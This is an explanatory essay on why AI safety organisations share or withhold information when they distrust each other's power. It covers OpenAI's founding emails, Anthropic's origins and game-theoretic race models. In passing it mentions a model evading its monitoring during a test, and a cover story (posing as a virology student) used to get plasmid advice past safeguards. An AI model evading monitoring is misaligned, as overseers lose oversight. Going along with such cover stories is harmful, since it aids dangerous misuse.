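# Coordination and information sharing among AI safety organisations that disagree about who should hold power

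## The organisations, their shared goal and what they could share

Dozens of organisations say they work to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Some build AI, some test it, and others campaign against it, fund research on it or advise governments about it. The term "safety actor" covers every organisation that describes its work this way, including companies that other safety actors regard as the main source of the danger.

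These organisations could help each other in ways that range from sharing a warning about a criminal who uses chatbots to agreeing to slow their research, but they often decline to. This is partly because of commercial secrecy. They also disagree about who should hold power over advanced AI, which discourages cooperation because cooperating usually gives somebody more influence.

### Five kinds of safety actor

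Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable AI models. They have nearly everything other safety organisations want: the models, records of how people use them, and staff who know how to build them. But they are short of credibility. In August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (Fortune, 2026). A company cannot fix that by vouching for itself, so it needs assessments from outsiders whom people will believe.

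Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. They need access to the models, preferably before release, and often more than an ordinary customer gets. Amodei said in early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it. If he is right, a developer that monitors those users will learn things that outside testers can't learn unless the developer shares them.

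Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar testing and can also draw on secret intelligence about weapons and hostile states. Amodei described their tests of Anthropic's models as a collaboration, and an institute that depends on collaboration has to stay on decent terms with the company it tests.

Campaign groups try to change what governments and companies do. ControlAI works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy, and in November 2026 it organised the MisAnthropic Statement against Anthropic. Such groups can bring public pressure that evaluators and institutes cannot, but they need reliable facts from inside the companies, which former employees sometimes provide. On the day Anthropic's shares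 began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable AI systems). One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company two months earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

Funders pay for much of the work that earns no revenue. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large one. A funder needs honest accounts of what its money would achieve, and can attach conditions to its grants. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the company's founding correspondence, contains an early example. In September 2017 an adviser, Shivon Zilis, reported that "Holden" was annoyed by OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and had suggested a larger gift if it stayed a nonprofit. She was presumably referring to Holden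 Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy.

The organisations differ greatly in size. According to Nolan, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and a market value of about $1 trillion by late November 2026. No evaluator or campaign group is close to that size.

### Loss of control and power concentration

Safety actors worry about two outcomes in particular. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot correct. Power concentration means a small group, whether a company, a government or a faction within one, gaining lasting control over others through advanced AI. People inside the companies also worry about power concentration. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario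 Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

A measure against one of these dangers can worsen the other. In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), an interview film by Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei recalled that some companies given early access to a new model called it a "super weapon" and asked Anthropic not to release it. If a developer agrees to such a request, fewer people can use the model for crime, and fewer can run it carelessly with its safeguards off, which could lead to a loss of control. But the developer and its chosen partners then have a tool that nobody else can match, and the developer decides who else gets it. Both effects are larger for more dangerous models.

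Giving AI technology away can keep one group from controlling it, but also makes it available to careless or unscrupulous groups. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the emails warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, explained the concern to his colleagues. If AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump in ability, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that the "Open" in its name meant sharing the benefits. Musk answered "Yup". Withholding research offers some protection against careless outsiders, but requires everyone else to trust OpenAI.

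### What they could share

Six kinds of information matter most, and some would help a competitor more than others. Several developers already share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

| Kind of information | Example | Does it help the receiver compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | A criminal group is using chatbots to write malicious software | Hardly; the receiver can block the same group |
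| Ways safeguards fail | A form of words that gets weapons advice out of a model | A little; the receiver saves the cost of finding the flaw |
| Evaluation results | An unreleased model's scores on a hacking test | Yes, if detailed: they show where the sender is ahead |
| Safety research | A method for training a model to follow written principles | Often, since a more reliable model is also a better product |
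| Incident reports | A model evaded its monitoring during a test | Slightly, though a rival can use the embarrassment |
| Strategic plans | The date and size of the next training run | A great deal |

Safeguard failures look like the easiest case for sharing. Amodei gave the example of a user who claims to be taking a virology class at Stanford and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small loop of DNA. A cover story that gets past one company's safeguards may well get past another's, so a private report protects both companies. A malicious user could also learn the method from that report, so companies have a reason unrelated to competition to choose its recipients carefully.

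It is harder to say whether companies will share safety research, because its commercial value changes. Amodei said that Anthropic had worked for four years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and had published all of that work although it had no commercial value. He added that it was just beginning to have some. A company may reconsider sharing research once that research starts to make money.

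In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Developers later used the same algorithm, known as PPO, to train chatbots to follow human preferences, so publishing it probably helped both safety work and OpenAI's competitors. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but went on publishing, it might be making things worse and helping Google "for free".

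Strategic plans are the most sensitive of the six, and the founders' emails show why. In another message of July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a second Google laboratory, had around 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He used this estimate to argue for spending more and securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage". But two rivals who wanted to slow down together would need the same kind of figure to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

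Sometimes a developer wants its rivals to copy its safety practices. Anthropic aims for what it calls a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety so that good practice spreads. It published a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stricter security for more dangerous models, and other developers published similar policies. Amodei said that they followed within a few months, but it is his interpretation that Anthropic's example was the cause.

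### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

Both companies started with people who thought that somebody else could not be trusted with AI.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. A month later Altman proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". The project was meant to keep AI out of one company's hands, but five men would decide how to use it when the right use was unclear: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

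Musk's draft of the founding announcement that December gave the aim of ensuring that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated". Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April 2026 he testified that the whole story began when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", roughly someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). Musk was a litigant recalling events from a decade earlier, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders feared at the time. They are consistent with his testimony, although OpenAI itself chose some of them for publication.

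By 2017 the founders needed far more money and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. A week later Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, emailed him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", a passage that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quoted. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or beat people at all kinds of tasks. They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would create "an AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing him.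 In the same email they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement either. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

Musk left the board in February 2018, later founded a competing AI company, xAI, and in 2024 sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on the accusations. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). Fear of Google had led to OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit, but its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk's donations came without conditions.

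Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and the public announcement was friendly. OpenAI (2020) reported Dario Amodei's departure in a general update on its year, and said that he and some colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research" (quoted on an online forum in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*).

Amodei has since said, at the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed with his group that models would keep improving with more data and computing power, and that the consequences would be enormous. He said his group left because it did not feel that those leaders took the resulting duty of care seriously. In the 2026 Bloomberg interview, he said that disagreements about safety were not enough to make someone leave, but that it was hard to stay while feeling that people were not honest and that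 "their values are not what they say they are". Several former employees also told Nolan that safety and distrust were behind the departures, and some added personal conflict between Altman and Amodei.

All of this comes from people who left OpenAI, and most of it dates from after the two companies had become rivals. Altman has said that he "mostly" trusts Anthropic. Amodei's remark about the facts is still credible, because he could have told a more flattering story by saying that OpenAI's leaders failed to see what was coming.

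His remedy was that "you go off and do your thing, they go off and do their thing". This created another frontier developer, as Altman's remedy had in 2015. Some safety researchers have since come to distrust Anthropic too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company remains true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center".

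### Three reasons to refuse

AI safety organisations may refuse to cooperate for quite different reasons, and asking what would change their minds is the way to tell those reasons apart.

Rivalry for gain is the familiar reason for refusing to share. Examples of this rivalry include Karpathy's worry about helping Google for free and the bidding for staff in December 2015, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. An organisation that refuses for this reason might still agree if the other side offers something of equal value or accepts limits on how it uses what it receives.

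The correspondent who warned Musk against openness and the founders who defended it all wanted AI to go well. They disagreed largely about whether a hard takeoff was likely and whether safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones. These are factual questions, and good evidence on either could have changed any of their minds.

Shared beliefs and a wish to work together do not resolve disagreement about who should have influence. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's expectations about AGI and his fear of a dictatorship. They wanted him as a partner so badly that they offered to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable", but they still would not accept his terms. A few weeks earlier, Zilis had recorded their one fixed demand, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Meeting it would have required a limit on Musk's power.

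In practice the motives are mixed, and the people involved may not be able to separate them. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same email he described the Partnership on AI, which several technology companies had set up to cooperate on the responsible use of AI, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

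## Why a shared goal can still lead to refusal

Brockman's two remarks to Musk are consistent. It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, but people may survive, and then it matters a great deal who is in charge. So an organisation can badly want to prevent a catastrophe and still refuse to do something that would make one less likely, because it would also help somebody the organisation doesn't trust to lead. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

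### A worked example

Suppose that organisations A and B are both developing advanced AI. Call the chance of catastrophe p, and call q the chance that A ends up leading if there is no catastrophe. B counts a catastrophe as 0 and a safe world led by itself as 1. It rates a safe world led by A somewhere in between, at v. B's prospects are then worth:

(1 − p)[(1 − q) + q·v]

The part before the square brackets is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The part inside them is B's average rating of the two safe worlds, weighted by how likely each is.

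B has invented a safety technique and must decide whether to share it with A. The numbers here are illustrative. Sharing would cut p from 0.20 to 0.15, but it would also make A's models more reliable, and therefore better products, which would raise q from 0.50 to 0.70. If B keeps the technique, its prospects are worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5v), or 0.40 + 0.40v. If B shares it, they are worth 0.85 × (0.3 + 0.7v), or 0.255 + 0.595v. Sharing is better for B only if v, its rating of A's leadership, is above about 0.74. B gains from sharing if v is 0.9 (0.79 against 0.76) but loses if v is 0.5 (0.55 against 0.60).

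A and B can agree on every fact, including that sharing would remove a quarter of the danger. A gains from the deal whatever it thinks of B, so it may sincerely believe that B is risking everyone's life to stay competitive. B may just as sincerely believe that A is using safety as an excuse to gain an advantage.

The answer changes if B can share the technique without helping A to win. If q stays at 0.50, B gains at every value of v, because the danger falls and nothing else changes. B would also accept a small rise in q, up to about 0.59 if v is 0.5. Even if B thought A's victory as bad as a catastrophe, with v at 0, it would accept a q of about 0.53. Warnings about criminals are therefore easier to share than training methods. This is also a reason to look for ways of sharing that keep q down, such as giving a technique to every developer at once or asking for something equally useful in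 return.

The same calculation applies to safety organisations that don't build AI. For a campaign group, the 1 stands for the world it most wants, perhaps one in which nobody builds superintelligence, and q is the chance that a particular developer comes to dominate instead. If the group endorses that developer's safety plan, governments may be more likely to adopt the plan, which lowers p. But the endorsement also makes the developer more respectable, which raises q.

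The formula leaves out several things. It gives p the same value whoever leads, but critics of a developer often think the developer would be careless as well as domineering. If they are right, a rise in q also raises p, and sharing could be a mistake even for someone who doesn't mind who rules. The formula also ignores any disagreement between A and B about how well the technique works. B decides only once, but real organisations deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish past behaviour. Finally, v can change, because limits on what A could do with its lead would make that lead more acceptable to B.

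The example also assumes that A will behave the same way once it has the technique, but in a race it may not.

### How a race wears away safety

The standard model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

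Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. In the worked example, enmity is 1 − v, and B shares only if its enmity towards A is below about 0.26. Armstrong and his co-authors do not consider enmity above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory.

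The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Those choices depend on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en).

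If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams can avoid. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e).

When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, which is the probability that its AI works, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level at least Δ lower. Its own AI would then work with probability at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore raise s to Δ/e before the second team would prefer to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a margin of 0.2, the winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 60%.

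For two teams and a µ of 2, these rules give the following risks. No safety level can go above 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(2e) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | x/(1 + e) | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 42% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever there is any. Surprisingly, knowing more about other teams' capabilities usually increases it. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner takes risks if the top two are close, which happens more often. Full knowledge is sometimes safer, though. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more and the teams dislike each other less, the risk is 67%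 with full knowledge and 78% when teams know only their own capability.

This result is about knowing who is ahead, so it counts against sharing detailed evaluation results or the date of the next training run. It barely applies to sharing a warning or a safety technique, which need not reveal anybody's position. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

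In the model, adding competitors usually raises the risk. With enmity at 1, µ at 2 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%. Altman in 2015 and Amodei in 2020 each responded to distrust by starting another team. The model's results support merging teams instead, but a merger requires somebody to accept another group's leadership, and people with high enmity are the least likely to do that.

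### When knowing more makes a race safer

The claim that knowledge is dangerous depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) kept most of the set-up for a race between two states, but had a better score raise a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They called the strength of this link "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a score lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

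When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners if they find they are close. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, knowing both capabilities was more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below that. Knowing neither was still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but a developer can hardly avoid knowing its own capability.

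The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But they also note that the public launch of Sputnik made the Americans speed up by showing them that they were narrowly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both examples to fit their model, so the examples illustrate it but don't test it.

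Whether developers should reveal their capabilities depends partly on how long a lead in AI lasts. Openness about who is ahead is risky if a lead of a few weeks could become permanent, for instance through recursive self-improvement, but probably safer if rivals regularly catch up. People who agree about who should hold power can still disagree about this.

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes a different assumption. It models two states that learn about a technology over time and can see each other's progress. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The option to wait produces two results relevant to sharing.

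One reason is that safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity at 0.3, each use of the most powerful version carries a 21% chance of disaster, and both states can hold back from using it. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both use it at every stage and the total risk goes up. In the worked example, A might respond to B's technique by deploying something it had been afraid to deploy, so that p rises instead of falling to 0.15. This is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already using their riskiest versions and any improvement helps, but bitter rivals are also the least willing to share. According to the paper, it is sometimes better to hold back a partial safety advance until it is good enough to cut the risk substantially.

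The other result is that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can settle for the weaker, better-understood version. The danger comes from a state that is behind but could still win by gambling. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams choose their precautions once and cannot wait to learn more, and a narrow lead makes the winner take fewer precautions if everyone's capability is known. Stafford and colleagues found that a tie is safer only when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise, the risk is usually higher when the laggard catches up.

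Neither model lets competitors make a deal and check whether the other side keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, mutual restraint replaces racing as an equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. So information that is dangerous to rivals when they act only once can be useful when they are trying to slow down together.

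Restraint is possible in this model because a firm that pauses can reduce the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the catastrophe is equally bad for everyone and does not affect the decision to wait or deploy, however severe it is. This can happen in the formula for B if p is the same whatever B does, because (1 − p) then cancels from both sides of the comparison, leaving only q and v. An organisation that believes catastrophe is equally likely with or without its cooperation will base its decision only on who wins.

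*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices added to a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict them. The most reliable predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafely. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned comparisons found nothing, and the players risked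 only their own winnings, so the experiment is a weak guide to what a company would do when everyone's safety is at stake.

### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make AI companies more willing to cooperate. They compared four outcomes for a company: both sides cooperate, neither does, it cooperates alone, or only the other side does. A company should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating is higher than that of not cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate. Five conditions make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the worked example.

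| Condition | Meaning | Counterpart in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to reciprocate | B expects A to share too, so that p falls further and q comes back down |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | A large fall in p when both share |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | A small rise in q when only B shares, or a high v |
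| Low advantage | Taking without giving brings little gain | A small fall in q when only A shares, or a high v |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | A high p when nobody shares |

Trust and v are easy to confuse, but B may trust A to keep its side of a bargain and still not want A to run the world.

Suppose A also has a technique to share. If both share, p falls to 0.05 and q stays at 0.50. If only A shares, p is 0.15 and q falls to 0.30. With v at 0.65, B's prospects are worth 0.78 if both share, 0.76 if only A does, 0.66 if neither does and 0.64 if only B does. B therefore does better by sharing if A shares and by holding back if A doesn't. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and here B should share if it thinks A is at least 44% likely to do the same. With v at 0.5, B does better by holding back whatever A does. If the same is true for A, they are in a prisoner's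 dilemma. In a single round, both would then hold back even if they trusted each other, and both would end up worse off than if they had shared.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had called for a way to slow development together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that each side should prefer mutual restraint to winning. The worked example suggests that either description can be right, depending on how hostile the organisations are to each other. Good monitoring may be enough for cooperation in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty, a limit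 on the winner's power or the prospect of dealing with each other again.

Askell and colleagues noted that regulation and legal liability can change companies' incentives by penalising carelessness. They also recommended correcting mistaken beliefs, including the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. In their view, companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. However, Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers worry about breaking competition law.

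Their simplifying assumption that companies care only about profit is doubtful. They called it close to a worst case because other motives will "rarely push against" responsible development, but Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk's terms because they feared a dictatorship. A developer that thinks a rival's victory would be terrible has a moral reason to hurry, and may cut corners that a company interested only in money would not.

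### Promises the winner can break

The obvious way for A to raise v is to promise to share power if it wins. Suppose that keeping this promise would raise v from 0.5 to 0.8, above the threshold of 0.74. If A breaks it, v stays at 0.5, so B should share its technique only if it is at least 81% sure that A will keep its word.

It makes sense to agree on such promises early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China agreeing in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. Both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. The commitment problem is that the loser can no longer make the winner keep its promise when the loser needs it most.

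OpenAI's founders faced a small version of this in 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman would not rely on Musk's assurance that his initial control would be brief. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Askell et al.). The promise addresses the race directly, but OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned. That decision is very nearly a judgement about v, so the promise is weakest towards the rivals that OpenAI trusts least.

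A promise is binding only if breaking it would leave a party worse off than keeping it. A court can enforce a contract between companies for as long as the government remains stronger than the winning company. No authority can do the same for great powers, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

Payments don't solve the problem either. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, considered a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of a race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to return, so the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

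Their alternative is for the leader to keep sharing some of its technology while the laggard gives up the most dangerous work. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard capable of rejoining the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the bargain. In the worked example, this stops q from moving too far in the leader's favour, so the laggard has less need to trust a promise about what happens afterwards. The arrangement can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but when the prize for winning is large, the gap between them must be neither too small nor so large that the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race.

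## The view that safety-minded developers should lead and cooperate with each other

Who wins an AI race matters more if nobody can hold the winner to its promises. Dario Amodei argues that careful companies should be at or near the front of AI development, raise the rest of the industry to their standards, and work with each other and with democratic governments. OpenAI's leaders hold a similar view but say they would leave more decisions to governments. This difference became important in 2026.

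Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on what developers do: which safeguards they build, how carefully they train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so if careful people abstain, others will make the choices that determine the risk. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

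Amodei believes that declining to build AI would have other drawbacks too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that declining to build it either forgoes such benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. However, he says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

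In the worked example's terms, he claims that p is lower when a careful developer leads. If he is right, even people with no stake in Anthropic have a reason to want it among the leading developers.

### How the race to the top is meant to work

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to mean that a company can show that a responsible practice is possible, and that competition for staff, customers and good publicity will then push other companies to adopt it. He says that people misread the phrase as a plan to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

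Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, which he calls X. When candidates accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he wrote, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Publishing also helps, because rivals can adopt safety techniques Anthropic describes, and the public can judge the industry better after reading a detailed analysis of its risks.

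Amodei admits to "a real tension" in this strategy, because being ahead helps a company raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

One company's restraint may achieve little. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. The delay probably hurt Anthropic a good deal and gave the world little extra time. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That may well be true, but every other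 developer can use the same argument to keep going.

Anthropic's founding made the world safer only if it improved other companies' behaviour enough to outweigh the risk of adding another fast competitor. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The best-known case is the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was the first policy of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. GovAI adds that these policies became a basis for regulation in California and elsewhere.

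The order of events suggests that other companies imitated Anthropic, but governments were also asking for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Anthropic's policy was probably the template, but at least some of the pressure to publish came from governments. Adopting a similar document is also weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than adopting similar precautions would be.

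This kind of influence can also lower standards. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitments to pause on its own. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The evidence about recruitment is weaker. It comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Recruiters at rival companies could confirm or deny his account. Amodei has also acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows other companies.

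### Whom to cooperate with, and what to withhold

Amodei proposes a three-step plan for slowing AI development. One part is coordination between developers, beginning with those in democratic countries, who would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support because the law restricts some kinds of coordination between competitors.

Democratic governments would form a coalition. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI and reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join by meeting the same standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually would. Until then, members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to their adversaries.

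He would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments where possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply. In November he welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but still opposed loosening export controls. Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude, according to Amodei (2026) in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. So this view allows exchanging warnings with China, but not supplying much that would make Chinese AI stronger.

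The race models give this policy mixed support. A larger lead can leave room for more precautions, which is a reason to deny chips to rivals. But the bargain that Stafford and Trager propose works only while the laggard could still rejoin the race. More effective export controls therefore give China less reason to believe that the United States would honour a deal later.

Amodei wants limits on democratic governments and careful companies too. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and cites the East India Company as a firm that took on the powers of a state. He therefore wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration that could block the release of a dangerous model, with safeguards against political favouritism. He also thinks AI companies need more internal separation of power than ordinary firms. Anthropic's attempt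 at this is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

OpenAI instead emphasises the role of government. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. This is compatible with the view that safety-minded developers should lead, as long as the government wants roughly what those developers want.

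### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic wanted different things. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

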